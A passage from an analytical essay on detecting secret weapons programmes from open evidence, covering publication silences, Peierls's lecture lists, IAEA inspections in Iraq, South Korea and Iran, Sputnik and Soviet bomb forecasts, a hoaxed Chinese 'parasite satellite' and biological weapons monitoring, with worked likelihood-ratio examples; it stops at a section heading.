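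German chemists may still have noticed a gap in Allied journals and drawn conclusions from it. Secret weapons research could even explain part of the gap, because Britain was working on DFP and the Americans were testing about 200 substances as possible weapons. But the DDT story is better treated as an example of how the inference can go wrong than as an established account of why Hitler held back.

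### The same silence with two different explanations

An example with invented numbers shows why the cause of a silence matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign country has a secret programme in some field. If it has one, there is an 80 per cent chance that publications stop, rather than 100 per cent, because a careful government might keep publishing harmless papers as cover. If there is no programme, there is still a 10 per cent chance that publications stop, perhaps because the topic has gone stale.

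The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the odds after publications stop are 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent.

Now suppose that the country is at war and censors a wide range of research, so that publications would stop with probability 0.6 even without a programme. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and the probability rises only from 10 to about 13 per cent. Counting cases makes the difference easier to see. Among 100 fields with these properties, 10 have a secret programme and 90 do not:

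| | Silent, with a programme | Silent, without one | Probability of a programme, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little other reason for silence | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 8/17, about 47% |
| General censorship | 8 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 8/62, about 13% |

The analyst sees exactly the same empty journals in both rows.

Flerov's case is nearer the first row. The American papers stopped in 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, so general wartime censorship is a poor explanation for their absence. An American who applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union in early 1942 would have reached the wrong conclusion, because any gap in Soviet fission papers then meant that the physicists had left for other war work.

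Even a 13 per cent probability may be enough to stop a government from doing something reckless. If Hitler had thought there was only a 13 per cent chance that the Allies had nerve gas, using his own would still have risked a nerve gas attack on German cities.

### Checks on an inference from silence

An analyst who notices a gap in publication should first work out how many papers to expect. If papers appear independently at an average rate of one a month, the chance of seeing none for six months is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. At two papers a year, it is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so a six-month gap is almost no evidence that publication has stopped. The analyst should also check that no journal issues are missing. Flerov was reading foreign periodicals at an air force posting in wartime, where some issues could well have been missing.

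Comparing neighbouring subjects helps distinguish targeted secrecy from general censorship. If papers on fission stop appearing while papers on the rest of nuclear physics continue, someone has probably singled fission out. If German chemists had compared publications on phosphorus insecticides with those on other insecticides and found gaps in both, they would have had good reason to suspect a broad policy rather than a nerve gas programme.

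When papers on a subject stop appearing, tracing their named authors is often more informative than following the subject. Their silence adds little to what the missing papers already show, but where they went is new information. They may have retired, changed fields or moved together to an unfamiliar address.

Some groups stop publishing because they have lost interest. According to a postscript to Dinan's article, a team at the University of Liège suddenly stopped publishing papers on compounds similar to the nerve agents in 1939. The Germans supposedly took this as a sign that the Allies had also discovered the nerve agents, when the Belgians had decided that the work was unpromising. The postscript gives no source, so the episode may not have happened as told, but researchers often abandon projects and seldom announce it in print. Other groups withhold work to protect a product, as AI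 companies may do when they publish less about their methods.

None of these checks can find a programme that was secret from the beginning. IG Farben reported tabun to the military before publishing anything about it, so foreign readers had no series of papers that they could have noticed stopping. According to Dinan, the Allies were so confident that Germany had no important new gases that General Montgomery had his troops leave their gas protection in England on D-Day.

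## People, purchases and buildings: the search for hidden nuclear programmes

A programme that is secret from the start still has to take specialists away from other work, buy materials and put up buildings, and these activities are often harder to hide than results. During the Second World War, Allied scientists tried to assess the German uranium project from such traces. One was roughly right using university lecture lists, while others with far more resources were badly wrong.

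### Who was still lecturing

Early in the war, British intelligence officers asked Rudolf Peierls, through an intermediary, how they could find out what Germany was doing about uranium. He suggested checking whether the people most likely to be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and he listed Werner Heisenberg first. Peierls told an interviewer for the American Institute of Physics that the officers found this name peculiar, because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain.

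Peierls was horrified, and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications. Each semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. He thought these lists were impossible to fake, because people at the university would notice if a professor wasn't giving his lectures. Nearly all the German physicists were in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects.

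Heisenberg was an exception. He was not lecturing, and a student in Leipzig who had written a paper on a subject close to his interests thanked a different professor for help. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was up to something. He then checked who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, which gave him more names. His overall impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program". (Some accounts give a share of the credit to his assistant Klaus Fuchs, who was also a Soviet spy, but Peierls described the search as his own.)

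The lists were good evidence because Peierls knew what a crash programme did to a physics department. He wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1993 that a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different. Suppose he had first put the probability of a German crash programme at 50 per cent, and that normal-looking lists had a 5 per cent chance of appearing if there was one and an 80 per cent chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/16, and seeing such lists lowers the probability of a crash programme to about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a document with nothing unusual in it can be very informative. The lists were much weaker evidence against a small project, since a dozen missing physicists would hardly have changed them.

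Peierls's conclusion held up. Mark Walker's 1989 history, which *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) describes as still definitive, found that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. German officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. Peierls could not have learned that reason from a lecture list, and he admitted that he hadn't identified everyone involved.

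### The American search

American scientists were much more afraid. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about making plutonium, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Houghton, in a 2013 dissertation on American atomic intelligence, argues that this fear grew mainly because of American progress. Once the Americans had found that a bomb was feasible, they assumed the Germans had found the same and had started earlier. Other evidence was poor. For example, Leo Szilard's claim that Germany might already have a chain reaction came from a friend in Switzerland, who had heard it from a German physicist's son, who had heard it from his father.

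The Americans also had German journals, smuggled out through neutral countries. These contained articles by prominent scientists on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors had closed to publication. Houghton thinks the articles showed a lack of German interest in atomic weapons, but American intelligence concluded that the Nazis were publishing them to trick the Allies into thinking Germany had given up on such weapons.

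R. V. Jones, who headed scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, read such papers differently. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), he noticed that the scientists had done the work in 1940 or 1941 but submitted it only between February and April 1942. He inferred that Germany had pursued a bomb in secret, decided it was not feasible, and then let its scientists publish to claim priority.

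American analysts took the lack of news about German uranium work as a sign of tight secrecy, and published papers as a sign of deception. This was illogical, because if silence makes a secret programme more likely, publication must make it at least a little less likely. An analyst who counts both as confirmation can't use the journals to learn whether a programme exists. The Americans' fear of a German crash programme was a false alarm, although it rested more on assumptions about German ability than on anything German physicists had published.

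Bush also tried to find the factories. In the summer of 1942 he worked out what a plant for making bomb material would need, including cooling water and a great deal of electricity, and looked for places in Germany that had them. He had given up by September, because Germany had ample power and a hidden plant could have drawn on the existing grid without a conspicuous new power station. Germany had no such plant, but Bush could not have learned that from his search, because he would probably have got the same result if there had been one.

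Later efforts were more systematic. In September 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific chief, advised the project's intelligence officers to track German specialists, large construction projects, and purchases of uranium, graphite, beryllium and heavy water. The officers also looked for factories that took in plenty of raw material and sent out almost nothing. From January 1944 a team in London under Major Horace Calvert used newspapers, physics journals and interviews to find recent addresses for most of the scientists it wanted. It estimated how much uranium ore a mine in Czechoslovakia was producing by measuring the piles outside in successive aerial photographs. It also listed the precious-metal refineries, pump manufacturers and physics laboratories in Axis countries, and struck off each one only after showing that it had no part in atomic work.

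Even a correct observation about materials could mislead. The Allies knew that Germany was accumulating heavy water and, according to The New York Review of Books, found this worrying. The stockpile was indeed a sign of reactor research, but the Germans were using it for small experiments and were far from building a bomb.

### Iraq's calutrons

Calvert's team had to work out for itself what nuclear projects Germany might be running. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear activity, by contrast start with a list from the government concerned. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency verify it through checks called *safeguards*. Until 1991, inspectors in practice mostly confirmed that declared material was still where it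 should be.

This did not work in Iraq. While the agency regularly inspected declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235). The plants used machines called *calutrons*, which send charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two can be collected separately.

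The Manhattan Project used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then stopped using them for bomb production because they were slow and used enormous amounts of power, and it published much of the technology. Western analysts considered calutrons obsolete and mostly watched for purchases of centrifuge parts. But for a country that could not easily buy centrifuges, calutrons were a sensible choice despite their inefficiency, because much of the technology was public and few export controls applied to it.

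Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much broader powers. In June 1991, acting on intelligence that included a defector's account, they caught up with trucks carrying calutron parts. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Open sources had failed to warn of it. Anyone could read how a calutron worked, but little public information showed that Iraq was building them.

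### Checking a declaration

The agency's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, the use of each building on a nuclear site, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit and take samples at more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two.

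The broader declaration makes open sources more useful, because a published paper can contradict a declaration only if the declaration covers the paper's subject. Before the protocol, a state did not have to declare centrifuge research that used no uranium, so an article about such research revealed no breach.

The comparison works roughly like this:

1. The state submits its declarations. Analysts work out the routes by which it could make material for a bomb, and what equipment, skills and sites each would need.
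2. They search the open literature. At a meeting covered by Exchange Monitor, the IAEA analyst Regine Schuler described extracting authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers and using software to map the links between them. This shows which countries and institutions are working together and with what material. PNNL (2022), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, lists typical questions, such as where researchers got their specialised equipment and whether their work is consistent with the state's declarations.
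3. They examine trade. If one country reports exporting a piece of equipment, the importing country should be able to account for it. Repeated purchases of suitable pumps, metals or electronics may point to a plant that no one has declared.
4. They compare satellite images with the declared plans of each site, looking for new buildings, altered security or activity at a mine that is supposed to be closed.
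5. They take discrepancies to the state, which may have a good explanation. If it doesn't, inspectors ask for access and wipe surfaces with cloths. Laboratories can then measure the isotopes in tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.

Clues from the middle steps don't have to be conclusive, because they only need to justify asking for a visit.

### South Korea and Natanz

South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, the government told the agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. In November, the agency reported to its board that the amount was about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. South Korea also acknowledged other undeclared experiments, including the separation of a little plutonium in the early 1980s. The quantities were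 far too small for a weapon, but the agency considered the failure to report the experiments serious.

The institute's scientists had published papers on the laser separation of other elements. Similar equipment can be adapted to uranium, so the papers gave outsiders a reason to look at the laboratory, but they could not show that anyone had used the equipment on uranium. The agency asked to visit the laser facilities before the protocol was in force, and South Korea refused. The agency learned whether uranium had been used only after the protocol required South Korea to declare such work.

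The first public lead on Iran came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group opposed to the government. On 14 August 2002 it announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published commercial satellite images and argued that Natanz was probably a centrifuge enrichment plant. IAEA officials confirmed this when they visited in February 2003.

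Where the exiles got their information is still disputed. They credited their own sources inside Iran, while some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence passed it to them, and American intelligence was probably already watching the site. In any case, satellite images did not provide the first public lead. They were excellent for checking a named location, but before August 2002 an outside analyst had no obvious reason to pick one desert construction site out of thousands. (Iran also argued that under its existing agreement it did not yet have to declare the plant, because it had not brought in nuclear material.)

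### Why nuclear monitoring works better than most

Nuclear programmes have unusually good indicators. Enriched uranium and plutonium have few uses outside the nuclear industry, and there are few practical ways to make them, so analysts can draw up a fairly complete list of what to watch for. A large order for centrifuge-grade steel has fewer innocent explanations than one for laboratory glassware. Big plants also take years to build, which gives inspectors time to act on a weak clue.

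The ability to follow up matters at least as much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes its two-year project with the research group C4ADS to search trade data for risky nuclear purchases. The project's machine-learning methods could identify 50 new leads from more than four million records, few enough for people to investigate each one. But the count does not show how many of the leads involved illicit trade, or how many illicit deals the search missed.

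A good list of indicators can still produce false alarms. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy objected that the tubes' dimensions were a poor fit for centrifuges and matched those of a rocket Iraq already made. The specialists were right, and because the purchase had an ordinary military explanation, its likelihood ratio was much lower than the CIA believed.

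Satellite images can show a building without revealing what is inside, which is also a problem for outsiders who use them to study AI data centres. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Yongbyon was probably the most closely watched nuclear site in the country, and commercial satellites had photographed the building many times. But a centrifuge plant needs much less space and electricity than the calutron plants of the 1940s, so it can fit inside an ordinary-looking workshop. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in April 2009, so no one could go in and check.

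### Can software find the hidden programme?

Reading technical papers takes analysts many hours, and several research groups have tried to automate it. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2022) calls it "extremely challenging" to use public data to anticipate the spread of nuclear expertise, because the data are noisy and incomplete.

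One difficulty is deciding which papers count as nuclear. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) started with 531,000 papers published between 2015 and 2021 and kept those with at least one keyword in the title or abstract. The keywords included "plutonium" and "spent fuel", but also "civil engineer", "hydrodynamic" and "international community", so a paper on bridge maintenance could pass the filter. Broad terms may catch relevant work that avoids the obvious vocabulary, but they also bring in a lot of unrelated research.

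Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) tried to infer researchers' goals before they reached them, in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*. They treated a sequence of papers as moves towards an unknown goal and looked for the goal that best explained those moves. They demonstrated the method on 29,196 publication records for a civil nuclear technology, as a proof of concept.

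A civil technology is much easier to track than a secret weapons programme, because its researchers have good reason to publish. People working on a weapon may publish nothing, or only the harmless parts. AI may also help them hide their work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes an arms race between technologies that make proliferation easier and technologies that make it easier to detect, but its argument is about future trends, and it does not measure how well detection works.

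A better test would use a case whose answer we know. For example, researchers could give a model only the papers available at the end of 1999 and check whether it ranked the South Korean laser group among those worth a visit, and how many innocent groups it ranked higher. No one appears to have published such a test as of 2026.

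## Public statements and dates: Sputnik, the first Soviet bomb and a satellite that did not exist

The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, but it tried to keep its first atomic bomb secret even after testing it. American intelligence was roughly right about when the satellite could fly, but its estimate for the bomb was wrong by nearly four years. Public claims can also be unreliable. The first Soviet promise of a satellite came before anyone had approved a project to build one, and in 2003 the Pentagon passed on to Congress a claim about a Chinese space weapon that originated on a hobbyist's web page.

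### The record before Sputnik

In October 1954 an international scientific council called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme due to run from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced on 29 July 1955 that the United States would launch one. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on spaceflight, told about 50 journalists at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen that a Soviet launch would be possible within two years.

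Ryan and Keeley (2017) trace how the CIA interpreted such statements in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. Siddiqi uses Soviet archives to describe the project from the inside in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. The table combines the two accounts. A "national estimate" is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies.

| Date | Evidence or estimate | Open or secret | The Soviet project at the time |
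|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 | A Moscow newspaper reports that Sedov's commission will work towards an automatic laboratory in space | Open | Exploratory research only |
| August 1955 | Sedov says a launch will be possible within two years | Open | No approved satellite |
| December 1955 | National estimate: a simple satellite is possible by 1958 | Secret | Spoken approval, but no government decree |
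| January 1956 | CIA scientific office: late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviets spare no cost or effort | Secret | The government orders a satellite weighing over a ton |
| March 1957 | National estimate: the Soviets are capable of a launch in 1957 | Secret | A much simpler satellite now comes first, but its rocket has never flown |
| June 1957 | The Soviet magazine *Radio* explains how to receive a satellite's signals | Open | The rocket is failing its tests |
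| July 1957 | A Soviet scientist tells another scientist that the launch will be in September or October | Secret report of a remark | Designers hope for 17 September |
| 26 August 1957 | The Soviet news agency TASS announces an intercontinental missile test | Open | The rocket has flown successfully once |
| 30 September 1957 | A CIA report on a Washington conference suggests that no launch is imminent | Secret report of a remark | Launch is days away |
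| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik reaches orbit | Announced after the launch | |

The secret evidence was mostly about rockets. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) reports that intercepted communications revealed in 1955 that the Soviets were building a large installation at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. A radar in Turkey tracked missiles from an older test range, and in August 1957 the U-2 spy plane photographed Tyuratam. This evidence did not show what the rocket would carry. In April 1957 CIA analysts wrote that the preparations they saw could be for a missile or a satellite. The Soviets were preparing for both, and used the same rocket, the R-7, for warheads and for Sputnik.

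Before Sputnik, public statements were the best evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, while secret sources were better evidence of capability. Technical publications, by contrast, usually reveal capability better than intention. By June 1957 an attentive newspaper reader could have known that the Soviets meant to launch a satellite by the end of 1958, and probably soon. That was adequate strategic warning (notice without a date).

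Analysts also read too much into some of the statements. Asked at a 1956 conference whether they would announce the launch date, Soviet delegates answered that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. CIA analysts took this as a sign that it would be launched from Kapustin Yar, the range that American radar was watching, but it was launched from Tyuratam. That April, Sedov had said that the satellite might not be ready in time. A CIA memo suggested that he might be admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans slow down.

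### Could anyone have predicted the date?

Firmin Krieger read Soviet writing on spaceflight for years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and deserves credit for showing how much of it was available. *Behind the Sputniks* (Krieger, 1957) surveyed Soviet work on satellites, rockets and interplanetary flight from the turn of the century up to Sputnik's launch. Krieger is sometimes credited with predicting the launch date from this material, but that is unproven. Because the survey extends to the launch, it is not evidence of an earlier forecast. Another version appeared earlier the same year, but RAND's description of it includes no predicted date.

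He could not have found 4 October in a Soviet journal in any case, because the Soviets had not yet chosen it. On 20 September, a state commission set the launch for 6 October. Then Sergey Korolev, the chief designer, learned that American scientists would present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington on the 6th. He feared they had timed it to coincide with an American launch. The KGB assured him they had not, but he moved his own launch two days earlier, to 4 October.

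This was Korolev's second false alarm about the Americans. In January 1957 he had asked permission to launch a small, simple satellite before the heavy satellite laboratory, which was behind schedule. His letter told the government that the United States had tried and failed to launch a satellite the previous September, but that launch had been a missile test. The heavy satellite's launch slipped to 1958, so without the change of plan there would probably have been no Sputnik in 1957. Korolev's misreading of American activity, based at least partly on printed reports, helped bring about the launch that surprised the American public.

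An outsider's best guess for Sputnik's launch date would have been 17 September 1957, the hundredth anniversary of the birth of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a founder of Russian rocketry. CIA Director Allen Dulles discussed the anniversary in a memo of 5 July but also gave reasons to doubt that Sputnik would be launched then. The designers informally aimed for that date during the summer but missed it, so the guess would have matched their plan but been 17 days early.

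The CIA officer Eloise Page recalled years later that by May 1957 her unit had a launch window for Sputnik of 20 September to 4 October. The earliest report Ryan and Keeley could find naming those months is from July. Siddiqi's chronology also gives reason to doubt her account, because early that year the Soviets planned to launch before July, and that schedule collapsed only as the rocket failed three times between May and July. Page probably remembered the July report as earlier than it was.

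### Who was surprised

The White House had expected a satellite. Dulles told the National Security Council in January 1957 that the Soviets could launch one early that year, and Eisenhower's staff secretary later said that the president had been worrying about it for years. But officials lacked tactical warning. David notes that the United States had no system for detecting launches from Tyuratam, and that officials learned of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement.

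US intelligence correctly judged what the Soviets could do but failed to detect them doing it, which explains why two histories can use similar documents and disagree. Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, call the episode a success. The introduction to David's collection says that US intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik. The historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that he was somewhat sceptical of the agency's version, since documents like these sometimes serve to protect their authors.

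The public reaction was much stronger. A former chief historian of NASA, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, thinks "hysteria" is the only suitable word for it. Representative William Minshall of Ohio accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". He had almost certainly not received the agency's briefings, which went to only a few members of Congress. But there were also public warnings that a Soviet satellite was coming, which the press and public overlooked. Harford notes that *Pravda* had reported the plans in 1955. On the day of the launch, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's rocket work for the Geophysical Year.

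Eisenhower misjudged the reaction, which others had foreseen. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) described the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another country suddenly put up a satellite first. CIA officials repeatedly urged haste for the same reason. Eisenhower nevertheless backed Vanguard, a rocket that promised better science but would not be ready before 1958. A more precise date for the Soviet launch would probably not have changed his mind, because he did not think he was in a race.

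### A good estimate made of guesses

The CIA thought less of its estimate than its later defenders did. A review of the March 1957 estimate found that it rested "more on educated guesses than on hard facts". Ryan and Keeley describe this finding as part of the self-examination that followed Sputnik, but David's documents date the review to 21 March 1957, more than six months before the launch. The agencies therefore already knew their evidence was thin when the launch showed that the estimate had been right.

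A second review, in 1958, noted that analysts were proud after the launch because the agencies had said that the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". A country may be capable of something for years without doing it. The estimate was also generous about Soviet capability, since the R-7 had not flown in March 1957 and did not succeed until 21 August.

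Later summaries tend to make the warning sound firmer than it was. According to the CIA's introduction to its released documents, its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. But in his memo of 5 July, Dulles called the information on timing "very sketchy" and said his analysts did not have enough evidence to give a probability.

### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009) give the official forecasts:

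| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946, CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947, CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948, CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948, British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949, CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
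| 20 September 1949, CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA made the last of these forecasts three weeks after the test. Further analysis made its later forecasts more precise but less accurate than its first.

Some scientists made better forecasts in public. In the 1946 book *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five years, which meant around 1950 or 1951. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years. A reader in 1946 could not easily tell which forecast to trust, although the reasoning behind them differed. Seitz and Bethe considered how long the work would take a competent team, while Groves put more weight on Soviet industrial weakness and the shortage of uranium.

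CIA analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but open discussion of the relevant physics had ended during the war. By March 1948 the agency's field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country.

The analysts turned to uranium instead. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and Britain and the United States had bought up the main foreign supplies, so the analysts concluded that a shortage would slow the Soviets down. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining poor but usable ore from deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. An old survey can't rule out deposits that geologists hadn't yet found.

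The analysts had secret evidence that contradicted the surveys. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium was useful for extracting uranium metal, and shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. That much calcium could produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that their estimate of Soviet ore reserves was too low to support such a programme. They should have asked whether the estimate was wrong, but they kept it and concluded that the programme was going badly.

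In June 1947 they also assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the American one of December 1942, and counted forward at the American pace to January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. This estimate allowed too little for the help the Soviets got from captured German specialists, published American information and espionage, and for the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

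Open sources therefore gave almost no warning of when the first Soviet bomb would come, although everyone expected one eventually.

CIA Director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error in estimating the date of the first Soviet bomb was only "a few months". He was measuring from the estimate's earliest possible date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out its most probable date, mid-1953. If an estimate gives two dates, anyone scoring it should decide beforehand which one counts as the forecast.

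### The parasite satellite

In its 2003 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon cited a Hong Kong newspaper article from January 2001. According to the article, China had developed and tested a "parasitic microsatellite", a small satellite that would attach itself to a larger one and disable or destroy it on command. The Pentagon said it could not confirm this. It cited the article again in its 2004 report and said it was still evaluating the claim.

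In *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, Kulacki and Wright (2004) of the Union of Concerned Scientists searched Chinese-language websites for the origin of the story and found more than 70 versions from the previous four years. The earliest, from October 2000, was written by Hong Chaofei, a self-described "military enthusiast" in a small town in Anhui province. He ran an internet bulletin board full of posts about secret weapons for a future war with America. Another of these weapons was the "scaring bow", a cheap device that every soldier could carry to make enemy pilots think a radar had locked on to their aircraft.

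All the later versions appeared to come from Hong. They used his descriptions, often word for word, and many carried his name. The Hong Kong newspaper tidied his prose, which made the story more credible, but kept the order of his points and copied several passages exactly. A US government service that monitors foreign media translated the newspaper's article. An American research centre cited the translation in 2002, and the Pentagon followed in 2003. News sites such as Space.com then repeated the claim and attributed it to the Pentagon, according to an article from the University of Maryland.

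In February 2003, five months before the Pentagon's report came out, Hong was already citing American worries as confirmation. He wrote that the American reaction to China's space projects showed that China must be nearly ready to deploy the system.

The story drew on some real material. Chinese engineers had published a paper in 1999 on small imaging satellites, and Hong's description closely resembled theirs but added a paragraph about how the satellite would grip its target. A British satellite launched on the same rocket as one of the Chinese satellites had also shown that it could manoeuvre close to another spacecraft, and some press reports mistakenly attributed this manoeuvre to the Chinese satellite.

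Kulacki and Wright searched a database of more than 10 million articles from Chinese periodicals and found "parasite satellite" in just one, in a speculative sentence about the distant future. This shows that the term was not in ordinary technical use, but it is weak evidence about secret work, and they did not say they knew whether China was working on such a weapon. Kulacki and Wright (2005) record that the Pentagon dropped the claim about the satellite from its 2005 report. The case counts as a false alarm because there was no evidence for the satellite beyond Hong's post.

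Copies of a report add no evidence, though an analyst who saw a dozen of the 70 versions might reasonably have felt more confident than after seeing one. Suppose the prior odds of such a weapon are 1 to 99, and one report by a knowledgeable source has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, giving a probability of about 71 per cent. If four of the five are copies, they would have appeared whether or not the weapon existed, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability is about 3 per cent. Even a ratio of 3 is far too high for Hong's post.

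Finding copied text takes language skills as well as search engines. Kulacki (2009) describes government translations of Chinese material on anti-satellite weapons as uneven, because many of the contractors have no training in aerospace engineering or Chinese military terms. When two people translate the same phrase differently, copied reports may look like separate accounts.

### How to read a public statement

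It helps to check first who is speaking and whether they could know. Hong was making things up, but even Sedov was a poor source on the Soviet schedule. He had a grand title and answered journalists' questions all over the world, yet Siddiqi found that no member of his commission had a direct connection with the missile and space programme. Korolev did know, but his role was a state secret. When he told a Moscow audience in September 1957 that both countries would launch test satellites in the nearest future, his listeners did not know what his real job was.

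A public statement's value as evidence also depends on what the speaker gains by making it. Sedov's promise in Copenhagen was easy to make and kept the Soviet Union level with the United States. The Soviet government would have wanted to make it whether or not a satellite was under way, so it was weak evidence of progress, although press attention to the two announcements appears to have helped Korolev get his satellite approved. The instructions in *Radio* were better evidence, because thousands of amateurs could listen at the stated frequencies and would notice if no signal came. Korolev had a motive for publishing the instructions too, because according to The Space Review, he wanted even "the most dilapidated receiver" to pick up the signals.

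The Soviet Union had reason to exaggerate its achievements, but some of its claims were true. When TASS announced the missile test in August 1957, most American commentators who noticed the announcement dismissed it, even though the missile had flown. After President Truman revealed the Soviet bomb test in 1949, however, Moscow falsely implied that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Colonel Jack White, who headed missile analysis in the CIA's scientific office, believed nothing the Soviets said in public. When Page urged him in July 1957 to circulate the reports of a coming satellite, he refused because the information came from the Soviets. She bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would fly, and won.

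White would have done better to look for independent evidence, as the US Air Force did with the Soviet bomb. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes. Burr describes how the Americans sent up more aircraft, asked the British to fly their own, and examined rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Each of these samples could have shown no trace of a bomb. Despite the earlier false alarms, the checks were good enough to justify an announcement within three weeks.

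Sometimes no independent evidence is available, and an unconfirmed claim may still be true. According to Shachtman (2008), the 2003 Pentagon report that described the parasite satellite also said China was building a missile to destroy satellites directly. The Pentagon left the missile claim out of its next four reports. In January 2007 China used such a missile to destroy one of its own satellites.

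## Biology: a concealed weapons programme and openly published risks

Biological weapons programmes leave fewer public traces than nuclear or space programmes, because they can use small buildings, ordinary equipment and a civilian cover story. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in the early 1970s, and foreign governments understood its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Civilian biologists, by contrast, have announced several dangerous advances. In December 2024, a group of them published a warning about an organism that nobody can make yet.

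### Why biology is hard to watch

Vaccine factories, breweries and bioweapons plants all grow microbes in tanks called fermenters. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that weapons facilities have few features visible from outside, and that peaceful and military work are almost as hard to tell apart from inside. The purchase of a fermenter is therefore very weak evidence of a weapons programme, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

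The quantities needed are also small. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, pointed out in 1993 that a militarily significant stock of chemical weapons runs to hundreds or thousands of tons, while a few kilograms of anthrax bacteria could cause comparable casualties. It thought less than $10 million might buy enough production equipment for a large arsenal. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which has few innocent uses, but vets and vaccine makers have good reason to keep anthrax bacteria because the disease affects farm animals.

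According to War on the Rocks, outsiders can typically see a programme once it reaches large-scale weapons production, dispersal tests or military training, but rarely before. A National Defense University paper suggests earlier indicators, such as the number of publications per scientist. An institute with hundreds of biologists and hardly any papers deserves a closer look, although drug companies and badly run institutes would also fit that description.

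### Biopreparat

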